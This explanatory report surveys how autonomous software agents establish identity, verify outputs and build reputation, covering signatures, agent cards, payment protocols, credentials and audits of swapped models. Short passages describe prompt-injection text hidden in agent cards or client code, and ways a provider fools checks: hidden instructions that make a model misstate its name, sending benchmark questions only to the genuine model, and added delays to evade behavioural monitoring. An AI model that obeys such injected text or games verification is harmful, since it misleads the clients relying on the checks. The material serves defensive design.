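# Identity, output verification and reputation among autonomous software agents

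## What must an agent know about a stranger before relying on it?

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues tasks and deals with other parties without step-by-step human direction. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work. Agents have begun to hire and pay agents that belong to other principals, and three sets of techniques have developed to address the risks. They cover how an agent shows who it is (identity), how others check what it delivers (output verification), and how its past conduct is recorded for others to consult (reputation).

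Suppose a client agent's principal is about to release a program, and the client pays an unknown provider agent $50 to find the bugs. An hour later, the provider sends a report listing four. The client wants to know who the provider is, whether the report is sound, and how the provider has behaved before. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The provider may be who it claims to be and still be bad at finding bugs. All four bugs may be real, but the report may omit a fifth that lets an intruder in. A provider with a hundred satisfied clients may have found that fifth bug and sold it to someone else.

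### Open systems

If both agents belonged to one company, its IT department could handle most of this by issuing accounts, keeping logs and switching off programs that misbehave. In an open system, agents of any owner may enter and leave, and no operator vets them all. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that participants cannot count on a common identity provider, audit mechanism, reputation system or means of settling payments. Agents can also advertise abilities that nobody can verify.

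People who buy from strangers rely on contracts, courts and personal acquaintance. Contracts and courts need a party that can be held to its word. Nobody can sue a program, so the client's principal would have to identify the provider's principal and sue for $50. The client may also be unable to recover the payment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible payments among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies, along with anyone's ability to open an account and move funds without registration or identification.

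Past dealings with an agent are not enough to rely on, because the party you dealt with last month may not be the party you are dealing with now. A provider's operator can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name, run a thousand copies under that name, or pause the agent while a complaint is pending. The operator can also delete the agent and start a new one with a clean record (whitewashing), or run many agents that pose as independent parties (a Sybil attack). Copying can help the client, because testing one copy provides information about every identical copy, which is impossible with human contractors. But the client needs a way to verify that the copies are identical.

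Contracts are still useful. When both principals are known companies and the job is worth $50,000, ordinary contract law probably provides most of the protection they need. Problems arise mainly in small, fast deals between parties that no one has introduced.

### Keys, signatures, hashes, certificates and ledgers

Nearly every proposed remedy uses the same few cryptographic tools.

A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. Working out *sk* from *pk* is infeasible if the keys are long enough. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message *m*, written σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns "yes" only if a holder of *sk* signed exactly this message. If the provider signs its bug report, the client can later show that a holder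 of that key issued that exact text. The client cannot tell from the signature who holds the key, whether the bugs are real, or how many agents share the key, since an operator can give the same private key to every copy of an agent.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has a practical method for finding two files with the same fingerprint. In the example, the provider can include the hash of the client's program in its signed report. This ties the report to one version of the code, so the client cannot later add a bug and complain that the provider missed it.

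A certificate is a signed statement by one party about another party's key, for instance that a public key belongs to a certain company. Web browsers rely on certificates when they connect to a bank. With a certificate, the client relies on the issuer's word instead of the provider's, which helps only if the client has reason to trust the issuer. A certificate is one kind of attestation, which is a signed statement by a party or device that something is true.

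A public ledger is a list of entries that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. It is usually built as a blockchain, which Allen and colleagues describe as a group of computers agreeing on the state of the record. Many blockchains can also run small programs called smart contracts, which might hold the $50 and release it when some condition is met.

A ledger preserves entries whether or not they are true. Allen and colleagues give the example of oracles, the components that bring outside data into a blockchain. An oracle can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining in New York. Zhu and colleagues, who generally advocate blockchains for agents, concede that a blockchain also cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning is correct.

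### What the client cannot see

Economists distinguish two kinds of ignorance in a purchase like this one, and cryptography removes neither by itself.

Hidden quality means that the client cannot see what it is buying. Suppose a sound bug report is worth $100 to the client, an unsound one is worth nothing, and a fraction *q* of the available providers are capable. A client that cannot tell providers apart should pay at most 100*q* dollars, or $30 if *q* is 0.3. But if careful work costs a capable provider $35 in computing time, the capable providers leave, *q* falls further, and the market may end up with only bad providers. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

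Hidden action means that the client cannot see how much effort the provider puts in. Suppose the provider is now capable and the price is $50. Careful work leaves it a profit of $15, while a quick skim costs perhaps $1 and leaves $49. If the client cannot tell the two reports apart and the parties will never meet again, the provider gains $34 by skimming. A reason to take care has to come from outside the single deal, such as the risk of being caught and penalized or the prospect of future business.

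In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) connect the second kind of ignorance to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which whoever delegates a task may get a worker with different motives, who withholds information and works towards other ends. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect that to change once agents act for many different principals whose objectives are unknown. They also note that AI models are prone to overconfidence. A provider agent may therefore sincerely advertise a skill it lacks, whereas in the textbook case the seller knows the quality and the buyer does not. When the client later discovers the missed fifth bug, it cannot easily tell whether the provider was incompetent, lazy or dishonest, and the sensible response differs in each case.

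How much an agent must know about a stranger depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues class formal code verification and mathematical proofs as easy to check, since automatic checks allow delegation without trust, and open-ended research as hard to check. Bug-finding falls between the two. The client can often confirm a reported bug by triggering it, but confirming that no others remain may take more work than the original job.

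### A2A, MCP and the agent card

Two open protocols now standardise much of how agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, governs how an agent uses tools and data sources. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, governs how one agent delegates work to another. The client in the example might use A2A to hire the provider, and the provider might use MCP to run its testing tools.

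A2A treats the other agent as opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client gets a description of the agent, a task ID, and a series of status updates ending in a result, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The provider's own server issues the updates, so "completed" means that the provider considers the task complete.

An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a file it publishes at a fixed address on its website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". A card must include a name, a description, a version, a list of skills and the addresses at which the agent accepts requests. The reference does not mark the organisation behind the agent or a signature as required. A skill is supposed to be something the agent is likely to succeed at, but the provider writes the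 entry, and Ghumare advises developers that the examples under each skill are closer to product copy than to documentation.

So a card that offers expert bug-finding shows only that somebody wrote those words, and it may not even be the provider's card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, warns that the client fetches the card before any trust exists, and that an attacker who substitutes another card can redirect the client's requests, along with its source code, to a different machine. A card can also contain text meant to manipulate the client's language model. Signing the card protects it against tampering but, in Ghumare's summary, does not settle identity, because the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. A2A also has no standard registry of agents and leaves payment to other protocols.

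### From Contract Net to agents that pay

The idea of agents hiring agents is much older than language models. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, one agent announces a task, others bid according to their abilities, and the announcer picks a winner. Researchers in the 1990s developed common languages for such exchanges, first KQML and then the standards of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2026) explain why these systems never spread across the open web. The standards were complex and fitted badly with the simple request-and-reply design of websites, and even agents that followed them needed side agreements before they could work together. The Semantic Web, a project of the 2000s to annotate web pages so that machines could reason about them, stalled largely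 because nobody had a good reason to pay for the annotation. The underlying cause of both failures, they argue, was that agents were not capable enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Dealing with strangers therefore became a practical problem among people first. The auction site eBay opened in 1995 and soon let buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. A few years later, users of file-sharing networks such as Gnutella were downloading from machines they knew nothing about, some of which served corrupt or mislabelled files. Computer scientists began to work out how such networks could compute reputations without a central operator. Much of the mathematics of reputation dates from that period.

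Language models supplied the missing capability. Early experiments such as AutoGPT in 2023 had a model plan and carry out tasks on the web. MCP and A2A followed, and then ways for agents to pay. One of these, x402, revives a long-unused web status code, 402 "Payment Required". As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes it, the client requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in a digital token pegged to the dollar. The main attraction is a lower cost than card payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard card-processing fee of 2.9% plus $0.30, which comes to a tolerable $1.75 on the $50 bug hunt but thirty times the price of a one-cent request to a testing tool.

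Under x402, the client signs the payment before seeing any output. *A402* (2026) proposes to tie payment to the execution of the service, but a provider can execute a service and still produce a poor report. Commercial marketplaces have the same gap. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one for agents in June 2026. Its technology gives agents wallets and persistent identities, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes OKX's promise that agents "pay only when results are delivered", but an agent can deliver a bad bug report. Mastercard started a service for payments between agents, also in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

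It remains unclear how much real trade the hundreds of millions of x402 payments cited by enthusiasts represent. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on payments on the Base blockchain. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the study could name, and at most $20.3 million, or 46% of the total value, was not provably manufactured. The roughly hundredfold gap between those figures is itself an example of the problem, since a public ledger recorded every payment, yet outside observers still cannot establish who was paying whom, or for what.

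### Three problems, or fewer

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, has a separate public registry for each of the three questions, covering identity, reputation and validation. Zhu and colleagues instead divide the problem under five headings. One covers an agent's identity and claimed abilities, and another covers reputation, payment and disputes. The other three cover the limits of an agent's authority, the origin of its information, and how well a group of agents resists bad members.

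The strong version of the three-way claim is that solving any two of the problems leaves the third unsolved. A single realistic setting in which a mechanism for one problem also solves another would count against it. If the client could check the bug report fully and easily before paying, it would have much less reason to care who wrote the report or what that party did last year. It would still have some reason, because checking the report wouldn't show whether the provider sold the fifth bug. Reputation looks less independent than identity and output verification, because a track record needs an identifier to attach to and outcomes that somebody has judged. But reputation could depend on both and still give the client information that neither provides.

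## How does an agent show who it is and for whom it acts?

The client has to decide what it wants to identify before it asks the provider for proof of identity. If the bug report is worthless and the client wants its $50 back, it needs to know who the provider's principal is. The provider's model and instructions would be more useful for judging whether the next report will be any better. If the source code leaks, it helps to know which running copy of the provider handled the code.

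### Instances, services, weights, keys and principals

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *IDs for AI Systems* for identifying each running copy of a system, which they call an instance. An instance belongs to one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session, and even regenerating a response creates a new one. They chose this level because two instances of the same system can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. User accounts are too coarse because one user can run many instances. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one aeroplane but leads to records about both that aeroplane and its type. An ID for an AI system would likewise contain a unique identifier plus attributes, such as test results, past incidents or a link to the instance that created this one.

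*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to agents, so that an instance also has its own memory and set of tools. A client can also look at the levels that *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the configured service built on them, and the process running at a given moment. With the holder of a key and the principal, there are five candidates for the agent's identity, and copying, updating or selling an agent affects them differently.

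| What the identifier refers to | After copying | After an update | After a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | The copy is a new instance and needs its own identifier | The old instance usually ends | Rarely arises, since many instances last only minutes |
| Deployed service | Many instances answer to one name | The name stays, though behaviour may change | The name passes to a new owner, perhaps without clients noticing |
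| Model weights | All copies have the same hash | Any change to the weights gives a new hash | The hash stays the same, and the seller may keep a copy |
| Key holder | Agents with the same key look identical | Nothing changes | The seller can hand over the key and also keep it |
| Principal | One principal answers for every copy | Nothing changes | Somebody must cancel the old link and make a new one |

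A hash of the model's weights covers only part of what the client cares about. An operator could add "skip any file longer than 1,000 lines" to the provider's instructions without changing the weights. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in the configured service, because an attacker can insert instructions or steal credentials without changing the model. A usable system therefore has to identify several of these things and link them, and the mechanisms below differ mainly in which links they make.

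### Proof that the provider holds a key

The basic exchange is called challenge and response. The client, which already has the provider's public key *pk*, sends the provider a random number *c*. The provider returns σ = Sign(*sk*, *c*), and the client runs Verify(*pk*, *c*, σ). The number has to be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record one answer and replay it. With 128 random bits, a repeat is practically impossible.

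In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) prove that this exchange stops impersonation as long as nobody can forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier. An impostor that presents the provider's identifier cannot produce the required signature, and if it presents its own, the client looks it up and finds the impostor. The exchange does not prevent Sybil attacks, which Ramil and colleagues leave to registration fees.

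An impostor can defeat the bare exchange by passing the client's challenge, *c*, to the real provider as its own and returning the answer to the client. Well-designed protocols prevent this by having the provider sign details of the connection together with *c*, as secure websites do.

The client must still trust the source of the public key, and the operator must keep the private key secret. Even then, the key does not reveal who operates the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also doesn't show whether the agent's code is intact.

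Many agents carry only an API key or a bearer token, a secret string that works for whoever presents it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that operators leave these strings unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that people give agents their own passwords. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent parties with their own identities. One remedy, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a key and makes the sender sign each request with that key, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

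### Names tied to internet domains

A public key is a long number, and a client that has never seen it before cannot tell whose it is. The Agent Name Service (ANS), an open specification still in draft, links the key to an internet domain. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the sample name ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, which combines a version number with an address under a domain. The client checks that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the other party holds the key.

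A certificate links the key to the name. If the certificate's issuer makes a mistake or is compromised, an impostor can obtain a valid certificate for the provider's name. ANS therefore adds a transparency log, a public list where entries can be added but not removed unnoticed. The owner of example.com can watch the log for registrations it never requested.

Such logs usually store their entries in a tree of hashes. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one root hash stands for the whole list. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes only about log₂ *n* hashes, or 20 for a million entries. If the log's operator alters an old entry, the root changes, and anyone who kept the earlier root can show that the log was tampered with. However, the log exposes a false registration only after it has happened, and by then the client may already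 have sent its source code to the wrong machine.

The client relies on the domain registrar, the certificate issuer, and someone watching the log. A fraudster can still buy a domain that differs from the real one by a hyphen. Domains also expire, and the next owner gets the name but not the staff or software behind it. The version number can alert clients to an update only if the operator changes it. ANS is presented only as a way to establish identity: "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

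### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, do not need a domain registrar. In the usual design, the agent's software generates a key pair and derives the identifier from the public key. Looking up the identifier returns a document, often stored on a blockchain, that lists the agent's current keys and network addresses. Ramil and colleagues think that centrally issued names, such as email addresses, suit agents badly because operators clone and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that share no registrar.

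Anyone can create such an identifier, so the client can learn little more from it than whether it has dealt with this provider before. Verifiable credentials supply further information about the provider. Suppose a testing laboratory gives the provider a program with 50 planted bugs, and the provider finds 41. The laboratory signs a statement of this result that names the provider's identifier, and the provider keeps the statement. When a client asks for evidence of skill, the provider presents the statement and answers a fresh challenge to show that it holds the key matching the identifier. The client then checks the laboratory's signature, the expiry date, and a public registry where the laboratory can revoke statements.

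As with any certificate, the client has to trust the issuer, and nothing stops the provider's operator from setting up its own laboratory. Even an accurate credential can become outdated. If the laboratory ran its test in November and the operator switched to a cheaper model in December, every signature will still verify. Short expiry dates help, but they require repeated tests, which are hard to fund from a $50 job.

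### Identities for running processes

The more common approach inside companies is to identify the process. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) explains that employee accounts suit agents badly because they are designed for people who stay for years, whereas an agent may be short-lived, update itself, and act for many users at once. The Coalition proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity.

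SPIFFE, short for Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, already does this for ordinary software. When a process requests an identity, the company's identity service checks the process's properties, such as the machine it runs on and the account that started it, against the operator's rules. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate. A thousand copies of the provider can each get a certificate without anyone enrolling them by hand, and a stolen certificate is useful only briefly.

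Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature technology for authenticating agents, but note that it authenticates the container (the packaged program) and doesn't guarantee what the program will do. Ramil and colleagues add that it doesn't show which model weights are running. Many agents send their questions to a model hosted by another company, and the certificate then covers only the program that sends them.

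An outside client gets less from SPIFFE than the company does, because the provider's own operator runs the identity service. The client learns only that the operator vouches for its own process. This can still be useful after a leak, because a cooperative operator could work out which of its thousand copies had the source code.

### Tokens that record who authorised what

The provider also wants to know whether the client agent is allowed to spend $50 and to show the source code to outsiders.

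Most systems handle permission with OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets software use an account without knowing its password. The principal signs in to an authorisation server and approves a limited set of actions. The server gives the agent a signed token, and any service that receives the token checks the signature, the permitted actions, the expiry time and whether the token was meant for that service. A good token names both the principal and the agent, so the records show who acted and on whose authority.

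Permissions should shrink as agents pass them on. Suppose the principal lets the client agent read three code repositories until midnight. The client gives the provider access to one of them for two hours, and the provider hires a testing agent that may only run the program. If *P*₁ is the set of actions the principal approved and *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on are the sets held further down the chain, each *P*ₖ₊₁ must be a subset of *P*ₖ. OAuth handles the step from principal to agent well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain. This gap matters because agents in an agent economy are meant to hire other agents. NIST's August post mentions one candidate, transaction tokens, which would carry the original authorisation along the whole chain.

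Everyone has to trust the authorisation server. People also grant more access than they need to, and asking them to approve every step makes this worse, because they learn to click "allow" without reading. A less obvious problem is that an agent can be tricked into misusing a valid token. For example, text hidden in the client's program could get the provider's language model to copy the code elsewhere.

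Withdrawing permission also takes time. Ramil and colleagues describe a case in which Alice becomes suspicious after her trading agent submits a $50,000 trade on a blockchain. Large trades must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and cancelling the agent's authority takes about 20 blocks to become final. If Alice cancels 5 blocks after the agent submits the trade, the cancellation takes effect at block 25 and the trade fails. If she cancels at block 50, the cancellation takes effect around block 70, which is probably too late to stop the trade.

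### Linking an agent to a legal person

So far, the client may have a key, a domain name and a chain of permissions but still not know of any person or company that a court could summon. Chan and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent, an instance or particular actions. They compare it to the way licence plates and registries link a car to its driver. A binding can also cover parties other than the user, such as an insurer that has agreed to bear some of the responsibility.

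In the example, a bank could check the passport of the provider's principal and sign a credential that links this person to the provider's key. The principal should sign the link too. Otherwise, a fraudulent operator could name an innocent company as responsible for its agent.

The client doesn't need to see the name. Lin and colleagues describe a method that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. The provider proves that it knows a credential *m* and a signature σ such that Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) returns "yes" for the bank's public key *pk*, and that *m* satisfies some condition, such as that the holder is not under sanctions. The client learns that the condition holds and nothing more about *m*.

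But a client that learns nothing more has nobody to sue. For accountability, someone must be able to uncover the principal's name when there is good reason. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the information and could disclose the name to authorised parties, for instance for legal action. The principal then depends on the intermediary to keep the name secret otherwise and to protect its files from theft.

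Binding can fail because the named principal may be someone a criminal has paid to act as a front, or a shell company with no assets, which is still a valid legal person. Someone else may also have taken control of the agent, so the principal may not have ordered what it did. Lin and colleagues try to address this risk by having the agent check its operator's biometric data and prove that the registered program is running. That proof is already a type of execution check. Binding also does not limit each person to a single agent, which one-per-person identifiers are meant to do.

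### Can behaviour serve as a fingerprint?

In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues proposed ABCD, a four-layer framework that combines several of these ideas and adds a new one. The algorithmic layer (A) records a hash of the model's weights, along with the model's version and architecture. The behavioural layer (B) records how the agent acts over some period, including its response time and how often it refuses requests. The cryptographic layer (C) is a decentralised identifier with its key, and the delegation layer (D) records an owner and what the owner has allowed the agent to do.

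The behavioural layer addresses a weakness in the algorithmic one. Operators keep their weights secret, so after registration nobody outside can recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one. If the operator swaps the model, the public record still shows the old hash. The framework therefore uses the agent's behaviour to detect signs of a swap.

In one worked example, an agent's baseline response time is 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. The platform observes a response time of 280 milliseconds. The difference of 80 exceeds the tolerance, so the owner receives an alert. A shift of 30 milliseconds would not have triggered one.

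Ramil and colleagues prove that their check detects any swap that moves at least one monitored measurement beyond its tolerance. This result nearly restates the check's rule, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown which real attacks meet the condition. Their numbers are illustrations and do not come from a running agent.

An agent may be recognisable by its behaviour even if that behaviour varies. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that agents have any stable behavioural anchor, since the same input can produce different outputs. But the throws of a loaded die also vary, and enough of them will distinguish it from a fair one. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the random error by √*n*, so the mean of 100 response times with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds has a standard error of 1.5 milliseconds.

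The larger difficulty is that response time depends on the network and hardware as well as the model, so heavy traffic can look like a model swap. A dishonest operator who installs a smaller, faster model can also add a short delay to match the baseline.

Ramil and colleagues suggest monitoring more kinds of behaviour and tightening the tolerances. Both changes make evasion harder but raise the number of false alarms. A normally distributed measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. With 20 independent measurements checked once a day, an unaltered agent triggers an alarm on about 5% of days and has an 80% chance of triggering at least one in a month. Widening the tolerance to four standard deviations cuts the monthly chance to about 4% but misses subtler swaps.

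Who takes the measurements also matters, because in the framework the agent signs its own performance logs, and an operator willing to swap models would presumably sign invented logs too. In the worked example, a trading platform observes the agent instead, but a client that meets a provider for the first time has no such platform and no baseline.

Even perfect measurements would not single out one agent, because exact copies behave alike. Behaviour can give some evidence that the agent behind a familiar name has changed, but it is much less useful for establishing who a stranger is. Tests of which model produced an answer use more revealing measurements than speed, but they also identify a model rather than an owner.

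The delegation layer is meant to establish who is liable. The owner signs the link to the agent, so they cannot plausibly deny it after a disaster. Ramil and colleagues concede that this solves attribution but not enforcement, since the system cannot make an owner pay more than the collateral deposited in advance. If the owner is known only by another pseudonymous identifier, the client still needs proof linking that identifier to a real-world identity before it can go to court.

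### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-year. In April, Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidance documents, and rated only SPIFFE and the related WIMSE work ready for production. WIMSE is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It deals with the identity of processes that cross from one system to another.

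NIST does much of the official work on agent identity in the United States. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a NIST talk on 10 November. But the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may, so the unknown bug-finder is left out for now.

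In its August post, NIST argues that agents mostly revive old problems and that tools such as OAuth and SPIFFE are the right foundation. It is less confident about consumers. A shop does not control the identity of a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is in the early stages of developing ways to issue agents credentials linked to their users. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The August post had promised a follow-up on design principles, and on 27 October NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the official Doug Cossa's view that government agencies still lack a unified system for identifying agents.

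*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The session was about a basic confusion in OAuth, which gives each piece of client software an identifier. Its designers have not always been precise about whether the identifier refers to the software or to one running instance of it. The difference matters for subagents, because a service may need to know which program created the subagent, on whose authority, or neither. So the IETF was still debating the level of identification that Chan and colleagues had argued for in 2024. Another session, on tracing delegation between agents, was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to explore whether a topic deserves a working group.

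### Accountability and privacy

The main argument for identifying agents is that it helps assign responsibility when something goes wrong. If a travel agent program exceeds its budget or leaks a secret, somebody has to work out who gave it what authority and who should bear the loss. Chan and colleagues also expect identity binding to help courts apply existing law to deals between agents. They expect it to encourage trade too, much as checks on drivers reassure people who would otherwise avoid ride-sharing.

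Flanagan accepts much of this but worries about the privacy of the people behind the agents. Websites already track visitors, but an agent's requests can reveal what a person is trying to achieve and under what constraints. In her example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If different services can recognise the same agent, they can work all this out by combining details that each looked harmless. Companies have similar secrets. A client that sends its program to a bug-finder reveals that a release is near, and perhaps which parts of the code it is worried about.

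Supporters of identification have a good reply to objections about names. Flanagan herself points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and a sealed identity binding keeps the name out of ordinary transactions. But removing the name doesn't always make a person anonymous. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, and an agent that discloses its operator, region, software version and working hours reveals a fair number of those bits. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it may be difficult to stop a party that has obtained identifying information from passing it on.

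A stronger protection is to use a different identifier with every counterparty, so that two services comparing their records find no shared identifier. This suits the client in the example, because the provider mainly needs to know that the $50 is real and that the client is allowed to share the code. The client can prove both without a lasting identifier.

Another option is to require identification only where the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments in areas such as financial transactions, and wanted agents without IDs to keep their access to services. They also suggested that financial services could slow down agents that show no ID. Such delays could easily make IDs a requirement in practice, since an agent that must wait while others trade is at a serious disadvantage.

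The privacy objection seems strongest for private individuals who buy things through agents, and weakest for companies that advertise services and already have a public name to protect. A freelancer who runs a bug-finding agent from home has a harder choice. One lasting identifier would let clients see a hundred completed jobs, but also let a stranger work out when the freelancer works, for whom and at what price. Using a new identifier for each client would keep that private, but each new client would see no record of past work.

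## How can a client check that an output was produced as promised?

Suppose a provider promises in its agent card that a leading language model will read the client's program for bugs. Running that model costs the provider $6 for this job, while a cheaper model would cost $1. The client gets a bug report either way and cannot tell from reading it which model wrote it. A provider that uses the cheaper model instead keeps an extra $5, and can do this on every job.

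An honest provider can also pass on a false promise without knowing it. Many agents buy access to models from a reseller, or from a gateway that forwards requests to several model companies through one account, and the gateway could substitute a different model for the one requested.

Execution checks are meant to catch such swaps by testing whether the promised model, program or procedure produced an output. They don't test whether the output is any good.

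### How common are swapped models?

In an early audit, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (network addresses where a company serves a model). All 31 offered Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the team could run the genuine model for comparison. According to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the outputs of 11 endpoints were statistically incompatible with the published weights.

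In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three services using a fingerprint test, in which the auditor sends set questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed. On endpoints the team had built itself, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of model swaps. With a 3% false-alarm rate, about one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm.

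The test is probably less reliable at identifying which model was substituted. It matched two of the resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should do much worse. The closest match in the test's database may not be the model behind the endpoint, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests.

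Paying more did not seem to help. One reseller charged the full official price for a GPT-5 of doubtful authenticity, and another charged 9% above the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched those of a small Qwen model. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although a modest link could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

Gateways vary just as widely. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a classifier on answers from the official services and then sent 55 questions, five times each, to models at ten gateways. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, and only four gateways exceeded 90%. One gateway also charged 63% more for another model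 than its own published prices implied. The measurements cannot establish the cause in any one case, and neither audit drew a random sample of the market.

Some mismatches are accidents. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that blocked the most likely next words for weeks before anyone noticed. Users who wrote in English sometimes received Thai or Chinese characters. A mismatch therefore gives a client grounds to complain, but is not enough on its own to allege fraud.

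### Tests that need only the text

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) state the problem as a statistical hypothesis. For a prompt *x*, the promised model produces the text *y* with probability P_spec(*y*|*x*), and the endpoint produces it with probability P_actual(*y*|*x*). The client wants to know whether the two distributions are equal for every prompt it might send, but sees only samples.

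The obvious tests for detecting a substituted model did badly. Asking a model its name is of little use because the provider can add a hidden instruction telling it to give a different name. Benchmark scores barely change when a provider quantizes a model (stores its weights with fewer digits to save memory). On one broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% before quantization and 77.8% after. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's writing from that of its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than chance.

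Gao's team had used a more careful method that compares two piles of answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *k*(*a*, *b*) be the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. The auditor computes

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the promised model, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the endpoint, and E denotes an average. If both piles come from the same source, answers agree across the piles as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. To rule out luck, the auditor shuffles the answers between the piles many times and recomputes the figure. The auditor rejects the endpoint if the true figure exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

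A provider can defeat this test by cheating only some of the time. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that answered 20% of requests with a quantized model and the rest honestly. The test caught it about 5% of the time, which is also how often the test flags an honest provider.

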